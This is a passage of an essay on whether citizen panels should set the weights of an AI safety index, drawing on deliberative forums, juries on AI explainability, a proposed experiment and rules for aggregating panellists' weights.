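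Two criteria, cost and safety beyond 300 years, had no weight. The committee treated cost separately because the estimates were so uncertain. It left out long-term safety because it had assumed that no store would operate for more than 300 years, so it could not compare storing with burying after that. Yet the young people in the schools project had ranked long-term safety first. The committee assessed it by other means, but the case shows how the limits of a calculation can exclude what participants care about most.

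Members also compared the options as a whole, and the committee's independent evaluator, quoted by Espejo, thought this comparison had more influence than the weighted scores. Both methods pointed to burial, as did the citizen panels. The UK government accepted the recommendation, according to its *CORWM triennial review*.

### Freight routes, a catchment and an estuary

Participants had more direct control over the weights in Western Australia, where a new government ran dozens of public forums between 2001 and 2005. One series dealt with freight transport. *Western Australia's Freight Network Review*, a case study in the online collection Participedia, records that about 130 people attended the first meeting and 80 took part in later workshops on a disputed part of the network. In forums of this type, a third of the participants came from a random sample, a third from interested organisations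 and a third from people who answered public notices.

The participants proposed the options and the criteria. An expert panel then scored 21 options against 39 criteria, which comes to 819 scores. The participants met again to review the scores and discuss the criteria in small groups, and each of them set weights individually. A computer combined everything and showed the result at once. (Participedia's *Multi-criteria Decision Analysis* says in one place that the experts did the weighting, but the steps it describes make clear that they scored the options and the participants weighted the criteria.)

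Private weighting led some participants at a similar forum in the city of Albany to suspect others of giving dishonest weights and "biasing the final results in the direction they had preferred at the outset". Anyone who has seen the scores can work out which criteria favour their preferred option and exaggerate those weights. An AI index could reduce this temptation by collecting weights before members see any real company's scores, and by using invented companies to show how weights affect the results. It could also publish every member's weights without names, so that extreme weights are visible.

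Professionals sometimes serve on these juries. In the upper Goulburn–Broken catchment in Victoria, Australia, researchers combined a citizens' jury with a formal comparison of options for recreation and tourism. The jurors were natural resource managers, so the case provides little evidence about lay people. However, it suggests that weighting is useful even before anyone adopts the weights, because the exercise revealed crucial aspects of the decision that the group needed to understand better.

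Panelists don't have to agree on a single set of weights. *Weighting social preferences in participatory multi-criteria evaluations* (Garmendia and Gamboa, 2012) describes a study on managing the Urdaibai estuary in the Basque Country. The study used participants' weights to check whether an assessment held up under different people's priorities, and it let participants learn about one another's preferences without forcing a consensus. An AI index could do the same by publishing one ranking for panelists who put present harms first and another for those who put catastrophes first, so that readers could see which companies do well on both.

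Such cases are scarce. Ekenberg, Hansson and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation, Representation, Equity*, found surprisingly few records of public decisions that made real use of elaborate decision tools. People may also have written up only the cases that went well.

### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

The Freshwater Health Index, which rates river basins, already separates the two kinds of judgement. Stakeholders compare some of its indicators in pairs to produce weights. But the index's *Weighting Indicators* (2019) recommends leaving the indicators of ecosystem health unweighted unless there is strong evidence that some processes matter more to the ecosystem, because their relative importance is an empirical question. An AI index could make a similar distinction in at least three ways.

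| Division of labour | What citizens decide | What experts decide | When the panel would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens weight, experts score | The weight of each dimension | How well each company does | For several weekends, every two years or so |
| Citizens set limits | The lowest and highest acceptable weight of each dimension | The scores, and the exact weights within the limits | For one or two weekends, every two years or so |
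| Citizens review a draft | Which draft weights to question, and why | The scores and the final weights | For a weekend between editions |

The meeting times are estimates. The first arrangement gives the public the most power and fits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fairly well, since a panel would have to weight only six domains, compared with the 11 criteria that CoRWM's panels considered. The institute would first have to describe the best and worst levels of each domain, which is hard while reviewers are free to decide what counts within it. A panel that gave Current Harms 30 percent of the total weight would not know how much of that went to privacy and how much to military contracts.

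Limits would leave experts some room to respond to events. A panel might decide that Existential Safety should count for 15 to 35 percent of the total, and the experts could then choose 20 percent and explain why. Panel members may also need less time, since limits are easier to agree on than exact weights. But wide limits leave most of the power with the experts. The publisher would also have to show how the ranking changes across the permitted range, so that readers could tell whether the experts' choice mattered.

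Having a panel review draft weights is the cheapest arrangement, but the panel's advice is also the easiest to ignore. People tend to adjust the weights they are shown instead of choosing their own, and in the British debate on well-being the list of domains hardly changed once officials had published a draft. The publisher could at least ask members for their own weights before showing them the draft, and answer every objection in the next edition.

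None of these processes would work well if it had to be repeated every six months. CoRWM's timetable would span five editions of a twice-yearly index. In Western Australia, expert scoring alone could take several weeks to a few months. The institute could instead use one panel's weights for four editions and reconvene the panel early only if it added a domain to the index.

The costs are harder to estimate. CoRWM's few million pounds also paid for specialists, meetings near nuclear sites and much else, so a panel for an index should cost far less. Its four panels met three times each. If every meeting lasted a two-day weekend, the members gave between 290 and 380 days in total. VLGA also reports anecdotal evidence that juries take an enormous amount of staff time. A small non-profit could probably afford the first arrangement only if the weights last for several editions.

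### Which public counts

CoRWM could treat the British population as its public because the country has to manage its own radioactive waste. Dietz and Morton contrast this with climate change, where emissions in one country affect people everywhere. AI companies are closer to the climate case, so a panel of American adults would leave out most of the people who use the companies' products or could suffer from their failures.

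Panels in several countries would be fairer, since one country's preferences may not match those of others. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety was clear overall but not in China. The publisher could print each country's weights separately before combining them. Each additional country adds to the cost, though, and someone must still decide whether India's panel should count for more than Germany's because India has more people.

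A panel that mirrors the population can also give too little influence to the people most at risk. About 60 percent of Britain's radioactive waste was already in Copeland, a district in north-west England. A participant in a European project on waste policy, whose meetings Espejo describes, said that the community felt disempowered by CoRWM's process and that only a local veto would change this. A panel of 48 on AI safety might include nobody whose family had suffered serious harm from a chatbot. Such people could appear as witnesses or have reserved seats, but reserved seats would make the panel less representative. There is no neutral way to choose between giving everyone an equal chance of selection and giving extra influence to the people most at risk.

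Whether a few dozen people can bind everyone else is open to question, because they are a small sample and nobody elected them. If half the population held a view, support for it on a randomly drawn panel of 48 could easily fall anywhere from 36 to 64 percent by chance. The panel's claim to be heard rests on the lottery, which gave others a similar chance of a seat, and on reasons that outsiders can read and reject.

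That is enough for a published rating but, as with experts' weights, not enough for a regulator to act on the rating. CoRWM recommended that elected bodies ratify the key decisions on where to put the waste, and a regulator could likewise ask a legislature to approve a panel's weights before relying on them.

### Who controls the briefing

Whoever writes a citizen panel's briefing can influence the weights the panel sets. During CoRWM's work, the Royal Society (2006) complained that a summary of the specialists' scores could mislead people. Burying the waste scored lowest on one measure of short-term safety, which a casual reader might take to mean that burial was unsafe. The Royal Society pointed out that the low score was due entirely to the distance lorries would drive to deliver materials, but this explanation was in a 187-page report that few lay people would read.

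The Royal Society wanted specialists on hand during the weighting to clear up such points. CoRWM's citizen panels had asked for the same thing, and spent almost a whole day of their second meeting with specialists. But the choice of specialists can bias a discussion. CoRWM asked interested organisations to suggest names, yet got fewer critics of the nuclear industry than it had hoped. Its evaluator thought some critics may have stayed away because they considered the process too narrow or feared that others would misrepresent them.

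This problem would be worse for an AI index. Much of the expertise is inside the companies that the index rates, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on some of the issues that a panel would weigh. A separate organisation could run the panel, with a steering group of people who disagree about AI risk approving the briefing. The briefing should also say how sure the specialists are, because a panel can't sensibly compare privacy breaches with a possible catastrophe if it is told only that the catastrophe is "unlikely". Dietz and Morton criticised CoRWM for describing uncertainty mainly in words, which left its extent unclear.

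### Arguments against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for such participation is weak because many of these decisions don't need democratic legitimation. He also considers it redundant where democratic institutions already govern, and argues that it takes so much time and money that it creates new injustices.

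The first argument is a good reason not to require the publisher of a private index to let the public set its weights, since the publisher is free to state its own opinion. But it isn't a reason against inviting the public to do so, and it is weaker when an authority acts on the score. The second argument would be more convincing if legislatures had decided how to compare the harms that an index adds up, but most AI laws set particular duties and leave that comparison open.

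The objection about resources is harder to answer, because a publisher could spend the money for a panel on checking whether companies' claims are true. Paying panel members and covering their childcare and travel helps people with little money or free time take part, and choosing members by lottery stops the keenest volunteers from filling every seat, but these measures make the panel more expensive. If an index's evidence is poor, improving it should probably come first, because good weights can't correct wrong scores.

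### Participation without power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations take people's time and ideas and gain a reputation for listening, but keep all the control. On this view, a panel that only advises could be worse than none, since it would make an index look more legitimate without changing who sets its weights.

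CoRWM gives both sides some support. Many members of the public wanted to limit the transport of waste, so the committee added options for storing it at or near its existing locations. Dietz and Morton also credit the committee with reporting back to participants, which left no doubt that it had considered their opinions. The evaluator was less impressed by an early stage, when the committee finished its shortlist before most of the reports on public views were final. Participants could reasonably have concluded that the committee had made its decision before considering their views.

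A citizen panel could have full control of an AI safety index's weights and still change the ranking very little. In the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, no set of domain weights could reverse the order of the top three companies, because each company's letter grade is at least as high as the next one's in every domain. Lower in the ranking, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms had more than about 39 percent of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally.

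Weights would have more effect on the grades. If a panel gave Existential Safety half the total weight and each of the other domains 10 percent, Anthropic would fall from a C+ to a C. The organiser should tell members this at the start, so that they know what their work can change. Some panels might then prefer to spend their time on the dimensions or the pass marks.

The publisher can answer much of Sloane and colleagues' criticism by committing to use the panel's weights for the main score and by paying members for their work. If it won't do this, it could publish a score based on the panel's weights next to its own. Readers could then see where the publisher had overruled the panel and ask why.

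## Whether lay people can handle the technical content

A citizen panel's weights are worth little if its members don't understand what they are weighing. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, since researchers can test whether participants learn the facts, give relevant reasons, make stable and consistent judgements, and resist undue influence from experts or dominant speakers. No panel appears to have weighted an AI safety index. The closest evidence comes from deliberations on particular uses of AI, and much of the rest concerns other subjects, such as voting systems, illness and a power plant.

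### What participants learn

Deliberative polls are well suited to measuring learning. The organisers survey a random sample of people, send them a briefing, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In the better versions, a control group answers both surveys without discussing the subject, which shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

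In the first national deliberative poll, a method devised by James Fishkin, 301 people spent a weekend in Manchester in 1994 discussing crime. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell (2002) reported that participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. Kasper Hansen and Vibeke Normann Andersen (2004) also found a rise in knowledge among 364 Danes who discussed whether to adopt the euro. But such tests mostly measure whether people remember facts, and someone can remember the name of a safety benchmark without being able to judge its quality.

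In a 2022 Norwegian poll, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*) studied opinions on using AI to help the government decide where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. Of the 207 participants, 118 discussed AI and a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture. Both groups received a briefing and took part in a five-hour online event with an automated moderator, according to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*.

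The averages in the table come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Support is scored from 1 to 7 and knowledge from 1 to 5. The table reverses the original coding of the knowledge scale so that a higher number means more knowledge. The last column is a new calculation that subtracts the control group's change from the AI group's.

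| Question | AI group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge of AI | 2.39, 2.78 | 2.15, 2.16 | 0.38 |
| Own knowledge of how refugees are settled | 2.07, 2.56 | 1.91, 1.89 | 0.52 |
| Support for AI in settling refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Support for AI in sick-leave meetings | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | 0.80 |
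| Support for AI in parole decisions | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | 0.97 |

The control group barely changed, so the AI event probably caused both increases. But participants rated their own knowledge, and people can feel better informed without knowing more. Even by their own account, they didn't learn much. On average, they still rated themselves below "somewhat good knowledge" of AI, and nobody claimed very good knowledge.

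Support for using AI rose by about twice as many points as self-rated knowledge, but it was measured on a longer scale. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that people became more supportive because they knew more. The experiment can't confirm this, since participants might also have become more supportive because the briefing or the experts presented AI favourably.

Participants were also better educated than most Norwegians. The researchers drew about 24,000 people from the population register, and fewer than 1 percent took part. Of the participants, 61 percent had higher education, compared with 36 percent of those who didn't take part. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county barely changed them, but the researchers did not adjust for education, which may well affect how quickly people learn about AI.

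The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly of 2004 shows what lay people can learn when they have much more time. The provincial government asked 160 people to decide whether the province should change its voting system. Organisers drew a man and a woman by lot from each of the 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. Members studied voting systems over several weekends, held public hearings across the province and then deliberated through the autumn.

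Members of British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform voted 146 to 7 for a form of the single transferable vote, one of the harder voting systems to explain. Voters rank candidates, and a winner's surplus votes pass to other candidates at a reduced value. Patrick Fournier and colleagues surveyed the members repeatedly for *When Citizens Decide* (2011) and concluded that the members learned a great deal and chose a system that fitted their goals.

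A voting system resembles an index formula because both turn many separate judgements into one result, so the assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can understand such a rule. However, its members needed most of a year, which an index publisher could rarely ask of a panel. Their subject was also well researched, with decades of elections in other countries to learn from, whereas the science of AI safety is young and specialists disagree about much of it.

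### Forums on chatbots, agents and regulation

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several large forums on AI with Meta. One in October 2023, about chatbots, had 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A year later, participants in another forum discussed how AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, should personalise their services and interact with users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

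Five other companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, joined Meta for a forum on agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as having to ask for the user's approval before completing an action.

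This distinction is sensible, but a weighted average can't express it, because a safeguard adds the same number of points whether an agent is booking a restaurant or moving someone's savings. To reflect the participants' view, an index would need a rule, for instance that a company can't pass if its agents make large payments without approval.

A poll in October 2025 came closer to the work of a regulator. Participants discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. Comparing participants with the control groups can show how deliberation changes people's views about who should be responsible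 when an algorithm causes harm.

All of these forums asked people what AI should be allowed to do or what the rules should be. People can answer such questions without assessing a company's test results, so the forums are useful evidence about whether people can form views on AI policy, but weak evidence about whether they could grade an AI company.

### The reasons jurors give

People can know the facts and still decide for bad reasons, so researchers also examine what participants say. The study most relevant to weighting is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), in which two citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, took place in February 2019, and each had 18 members and lasted five days.

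Jurors chose between three systems in four situations. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and explained nothing. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
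| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors had good reasons for treating these situations differently. They put accuracy first in diagnosis because a wrong one can kill. One juror compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment because there may be no single best person for a job, and a rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time.

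Some of the jurors' points were quite technical. They noticed that only people who are well enough get a transplant, so a system trained on past transplants would have little data on sicker patients who might also benefit. Statisticians call this selection bias. Jurors also worried that doctors would come to rely on an accurate system and lose their skills.

Jurors also distinguished between calling something important and being willing to give up accuracy for it. Thirteen of them thought it was very or fairly important for kidney patients to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that offered one.

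*Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation* (Mannarini and Fedi, 2018) provides less flattering evidence from three citizen juries in Italy. Two juries in Turin, with 22 and 42 members, each met for two days to discuss giving more power to the regions. The third, with 50 members, met for six days to discuss a proposed biomass plant in the Tuscan town of Castelfranco. The researchers transcribed 20 sessions and classified each of the 2,133 times someone spoke.

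On average, 73.6 percent of these contributions were relevant to the issue, ranging from about half in some sessions to nearly 100 percent in others. It is hard to know whether this is good, because experts also go off topic and the researchers did not classify an expert meeting in the same way for comparison.

Almost none of the contributions offered a new argument or a new perspective on the problem. Mannarini and Fedi concluded that the setting did not help jurors create new collective knowledge. They think one reason may be that jurors had to complete set tasks, such as writing questions for the experts, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

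How much this matters depends on what an index publisher wants from a panel. Members can set weights well without coming up with new arguments, if they understand the existing ones and know what they value. But a publisher who hopes the panel will suggest a dimension the experts have missed should be more worried, and should leave some sessions without a set task.

A more recent jury looks better, though partly because its organisers helped evaluate it. In 2023, 28 Australians spent 18 days, mostly online, considering when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts, documents and questionnaires, and judged that the jury met 67 of 77 criteria. The transcripts show jurors weighing trade-offs, exploring uncertainties and giving reasons for their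 views.

The evaluators judged only whether the transcripts met each criterion, not how often or how well. Three of the four had also helped to run the jury. Frost and colleagues mention a stricter approach by O'Doherty, who looks at whether jurors' statements become better informed during the discussion. For an AI index, an evaluator could check whether participants who start by calling testing "important" go on to explain which harms it would catch.

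### Whether judgements stay the same

Health researchers have studied whether discussion changes the values people give to illnesses. Ken Stein and colleagues (2006) trained 15 lay people in the standard gamble, in which a person imagines living with an illness and says what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The group met five times over six months and valued 41 descriptions. Members could change their answers after each discussion. Seven people made 16 changes in total, and the average values hardly changed.

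This suggests that people who know a task well can give steady answers. It could also mean that members didn't want to admit to a mistake, or that discussing a value soon after giving it has little effect. The study had only 15 people and no control group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Discussion had a larger effect when people had to decide who should get treatment. Paul Dolan, Richard Cookson and Brian Ferguson (1999) divided 60 patients from general practices into ten small groups, which met twice, two weeks apart. At first, about half the patients wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and illegal drug users, but many of them no longer did after discussion.

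The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast seems plausible. Asking how bad an illness is leaves less room for moral argument than asking whether some patients deserve less help. Setting the weights of an AI index could involve both kinds of judgement. A panel may quickly agree on how bad a leak of medical records is, but change its mind several times about whether harm to people who chose to use a chatbot should count less than harm to bystanders.

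Another way to test stability is to give two panels the same task. The Manchester and Coventry juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators. They voted similarly in three of the four situations but differed on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B.

A new calculation shows that this gap is unlikely to be pure chance. If the 36 votes on recruitment were divided randomly into two groups of 18, the groups would differ this much over System B less than 2 percent of the time, though one such gap is less surprising when there are four situations to look at. Perhaps jurors in one city persuaded each other. A publisher that had run only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear public preference, although the Manchester jury showed none.

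Assemblies on voting systems also reached different answers. After British Columbia's assembly, a Dutch one recommended a modified version of the country's existing system, and one in Ontario chose a mixed system with both local and party seats. The three places had different voting systems and political traditions to begin with, so each assembly may have been right for its own place. That explanation is harder to apply to an index that rates companies around the world, because its publishers have to use one set of weights or explain why they have several.

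There is much less evidence on how long the effects last. The Norwegian participants took the final survey on the day of the discussion, so we don't know whether they felt the same a month later. In 2019, more than 500 American voters took part in America in One Room, a deliberative poll. About a year later, their voting intentions and behaviour still differed from a control group's. This suggests the effects can last, but participants might still not give the same weights a year later.

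There are also reasons to expect panel members' changes of view to fade somewhat. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that people routinely meet one-sided advocacy and misinformation outside organised events, and that many pay little attention to policy. A panel member who goes home and reads a company's advertising might gradually return to their old view. This wouldn't necessarily make the earlier weights wrong, since a publisher could reasonably prefer the judgement people made when they were best informed. But if the weights will be used for four editions of an index, the publisher should know whether the people who set them still agree with them.

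People who weren't on a panel may not accept its judgement either. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60 percent it needed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent did. Most voters had not spent a year studying voting systems as the assembly's members had, and teaching a few people in depth does little to inform everyone else.

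### Experts, dominant speakers and the briefing

Participation was uneven in all three Italian juries. Facilitators took about a third of all turns. Jurors took an average of 5.9 turns per session, but some spoke only once. When Mannarini and Fedi asked jurors how much others had dominated the discussion, the average score in Castelfranco was 10.9 on a scale from 3 to 15, compared with 8.4 and 9.3 in the two Turin juries.

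Jurors still thought the process was fair. In interviews, they tended to attribute the imbalance to personality or knowledge, and many felt that others had listened to them. Their satisfaction matters for legitimacy, but it is poor evidence that everyone influenced the result, since a quiet juror may be happy with a discussion that someone else controlled.

Citizen panels can have members set their weights privately, which limits the influence of dominant speakers by counting everyone's final answer equally. The panel will still miss any argument that a quiet member never made. Facilitators could ask every member to write down a reason before the discussion, and read the reasons out without names.

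Jurors in Italy also relied heavily on the experts. One said at the start they thought they could change something by their own judgement, but in the end "we just listened to the explanation by the experts". In Castelfranco, 38 percent of jurors had no clear opinion on the biomass plant beforehand, and fewer than half were against it. By the end, almost all opposed it, and several said the experts had convinced them.

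The jurors' change of view could reflect learning or undue influence. If the plant offered the town no benefit, jurors who listened carefully should have ended up against it. If the experts had left out its advantages, the same change would suggest manipulation. A before-and-after survey would show the same result in both cases. Wright-Arora, James and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Role of Publics and Deliberation at the environmental science-policy interface* that participants may feel they have to defer to scientists, even when the decision is political.

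Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) followed 12 jurors who considered the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed mostly while they were receiving information, before the formal discussion began. If this is typical, the choice of briefing and witnesses may affect the weights a panel sets for an AI safety index more than the members' discussion does.

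The choice of witnesses could have affected the British juries too. For the stroke and kidney situations, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported people after strokes. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference in jurors' votes. A rejected applicant might have given jurors as vivid a reason to want explanations as the kidney patient gave them to want accuracy.

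The Australian jury on healthcare failed three of the criteria in its evaluation, all concerning disclosure of who had influenced the process. The organisers did not publicly report everyone who had influenced the design, tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publish those people's conflicts of interest. These omissions make bias in the evidence harder for outsiders to detect, though they don't show that the evidence was biased. Nearly a third of jurors also felt they didn't have enough time, which may have made it harder for them to question what they heard.

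Conflicts of interest are more obvious when AI companies help to organise a forum. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents, and some provided experts. This guards against factual errors, but the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks it is too early for companies to release such agents would struggle to say so in answer to either question.

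Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more.

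These groups lacked the mixed membership, balanced briefing and trained facilitators of a deliberative poll, so the result may not apply to a well-run panel. It still gives organisers a reason to balance attitudes to AI as well as age and education, since a panel of mostly worried people could make its members more worried. The British juries addressed this by trying to match jurors' prior views on automated decisions to a national survey. For example, 64 percent of both jurors and survey respondents were not very or not at all comfortable with more full automation.

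### Which index choices the evidence covers

The table lists the closest evidence for each choice that goes into an index, including some from earlier sections.

| Choice | Closest evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two properties of an AI system matters more | UK juries on accuracy and explanation | Direct for that trade-off, but jurors chose between three systems and did not set numbers |
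| Weights across several dimensions | Health valuations, the radioactive-waste panels | Analogy |
| Which dimensions to include | The British debate on well-being | Analogy |
| How much risk is acceptable | Australian survey on AI and aviation | Direct opinions, but without deliberation |
| Grade boundaries | School-assessment panels | Analogy, and experts dispute the method |
| The formula for combining scores | British Columbia's assembly | Distant analogy |
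| Whether a benchmark measures safety | None | None |
| What a dangerous-capability test shows | None | None |

The last two choices require technical knowledge that the others don't. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 17 of 20 tasks involved in making a dangerous virus. A specialist would want to know how many attempts the model had, whether it could use the internet, whether the testers had removed its safeguards, and whether the 20 tasks include the steps that real attackers find hardest. The result could be reassuring or meaningless, depending on the answers.

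Lay people could probably follow such an explanation, since the jurors spotted the problem with transplant data. But noticing that something is missing from a technical report is much harder, and these studies don't show that a few days of briefing can teach people to do it. A deliberative poll therefore doesn't show that lay people can evaluate a model, though they may still be able to decide how much a privacy breach matters.

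Experts do better at technical tasks, but that doesn't settle how good they are at trade-offs. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast their jurors with 170 doctors in an earlier survey, 88 percent of whom preferred AI that could explain itself. The survey did not ask the doctors to give up any accuracy for an explanation, so the difference between the groups may come from the question rather than the people. To compare lay people with experts, a researcher has to give both the same task.

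### A direct test

Researchers could design an experiment that compares them properly. Nobody can randomly assign a person to be an expert, but researchers can recruit both kinds of people and randomly assign them to panels and briefings. Suppose they recruit 144 lay people by lottery and 144 specialists from fields such as machine learning, law and public health, and divide each group into 12 panels of 12. (The OECD threshold survey had 166 expert participants, so finding 144 would be hard but possible.)

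Every panel would weight the six domains of the *AI Safety Index*, using the same descriptions of each domain's best and worst levels. People most worried about present harms would write the briefing for half of the lay panels and half of the expert panels, and people most worried about catastrophes would write the briefing for the rest. Both briefings would have to be accurate. If the choice of briefing changed the lay panels' weights much more than the experts', a publisher would have good reason to worry about who writes it.

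Another 72 lay people and 72 specialists would form control groups that answer the questionnaires without a briefing or a discussion. All participants would give weights at the start, after the panels have read the briefing, after the discussion, three months later and a year later. The researchers could then see whether the briefing or the discussion changed the weights, how long any change lasted, and how much people's answers drift without either.

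Researchers could test the four abilities as follows:

- Learning: participants answer factual questions before and after, including some about what specialists don't know.
- Reasons: coders rate transcripts for relevance without knowing which panels are made up of experts.
- Consistency: participants repeat some comparisons with a narrower range of levels for one domain, which should lower its weight.
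- Influence: researchers measure whether members move towards the weights of those who spoke most.

It is important to have many panels, because members of one panel influence each other and therefore provide less information than the same number of separate people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in a panel, and ρ is the share of the variation in weights due to differences between panels. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, and 144 lay people provide as much information as about 69 people who never met. If the weights people give Existential Safety have a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment could estimate the gap between lay people and experts to within about 3.5 points. With only one panel of each kind, researchers couldn't tell whether a gap came from expertise or from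 one persuasive member.

If lay people and experts chose different weights, that would not mean the lay people were wrong, since there is no correct weight to compare theirs with. The two groups might value things differently, or they might have different beliefs about what works. To find out which, researchers could ask everyone how much they think each practice reduces each harm, then show the lay panels the experts' average estimates and let them revise their weights. Any part of the gap that closed would have come from different beliefs, and the rest would probably come from different values.

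Scoring needs a separate test, and this one can have right answers. Researchers could give experts and lay people invented reports of dangerous-capability tests, some with a planted flaw, such as allowing the model only one attempt at each task. If experts found most of the flaws and lay people found few, publishers would have evidence for leaving the scoring to experts. If experts also missed many, indices that rely on expert graders would need to fix their grading more urgently than decide who sets the weights.

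Paying the lay members would not be the main expense. At the British juries' rate of £500 for five days, four days for 144 people would cost about £58,000, before facilitators, venues and the specialists' time. The researchers should decide in advance what result would count against lay panels. A reasonable standard is that the panels' weights should be about as stable and consistent as the experts'. If the experts' weights also changed with the briefing or drifted over the year, instability would be a reason to publish a range of weights, whoever sets them, rather than to exclude the public.

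## Combining different people's weights and testing the result

An index with a single score needs a single set of weights, but members of a panel will rarely agree on one, so the publisher needs a rule for merging their answers. Under some rules, a member can gain by exaggerating. This matters less if changing the weights leaves the ranking the same, as it does for most of the ranking in the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*.

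### Means, medians and exaggeration

Suppose three panel members each divide 100 points among three dimensions. The table shows their honest answers and the result under four rules.

| | Current Harms | Governance | Existential Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Chloe | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Mean | 43.3 | 20 | 36.7 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 20 | 40 | 110 |
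| Median, rescaled | 45.5 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Independent markets | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Chloe wants Existential Safety to count most, but the mean puts Current Harms first. If she claims to want 0, 20 and 80 points, the mean for Existential Safety rises to 43.3 and the mean for Current Harms falls to 36.7. Both means move closer to the weights she really wants, so she gains by exaggerating.

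One person has less influence in a larger group. A member who overstates a weight by 40 points moves the mean by 5.7 points in a panel of seven, but by only 0.8 points in a panel of 48. Several members acting together can still shift the result. If all 48 wanted Current Harms to have 25 percent of the weight and nine of them claimed to want 100, the mean would reach 39 percent, which is about the weight at which Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta on the institute's letter grades.

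The median, the middle answer for each dimension, resists this. After Chloe's false claim, the answers for Current Harms are 60, 50 and 0, so the median is still 50. The other two medians don't change either. But the three medians add up to 110 rather than 100, so they can't serve as weights.

Dividing each median by 1.1 makes the weights add up to 100, but it again lets people gain by lying. Ben wants weights of 50, 10 and 40. If he claims to want 55, 0 and 45, the medians become 55, 20 and 45, which rescale to 45.8, 16.7 and 37.5. All three are closer to what he wants than the weights he would have got by being honest.

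### Rules that keep the total at 100

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem for residents dividing a city's budget, and the same mathematics applies to weights. Its "independent markets" rule adds invented answers, called phantoms, to the real ones before taking the median. With three people there are four phantoms, at 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 100. When t is 0, the phantoms outnumber the real answers, so every median is 0. The organiser then raises t until the medians add up to 100.

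For Ana, Ben and Chloe this happens at t = 20, when the phantoms are 0, 20, 40 and 60:

- Current Harms: 0, 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, with a median of 40
- Governance: 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, with a median of 20
- Existential Safety: 0, 10, 20, 40, 40, 60, 60, with a median of 40

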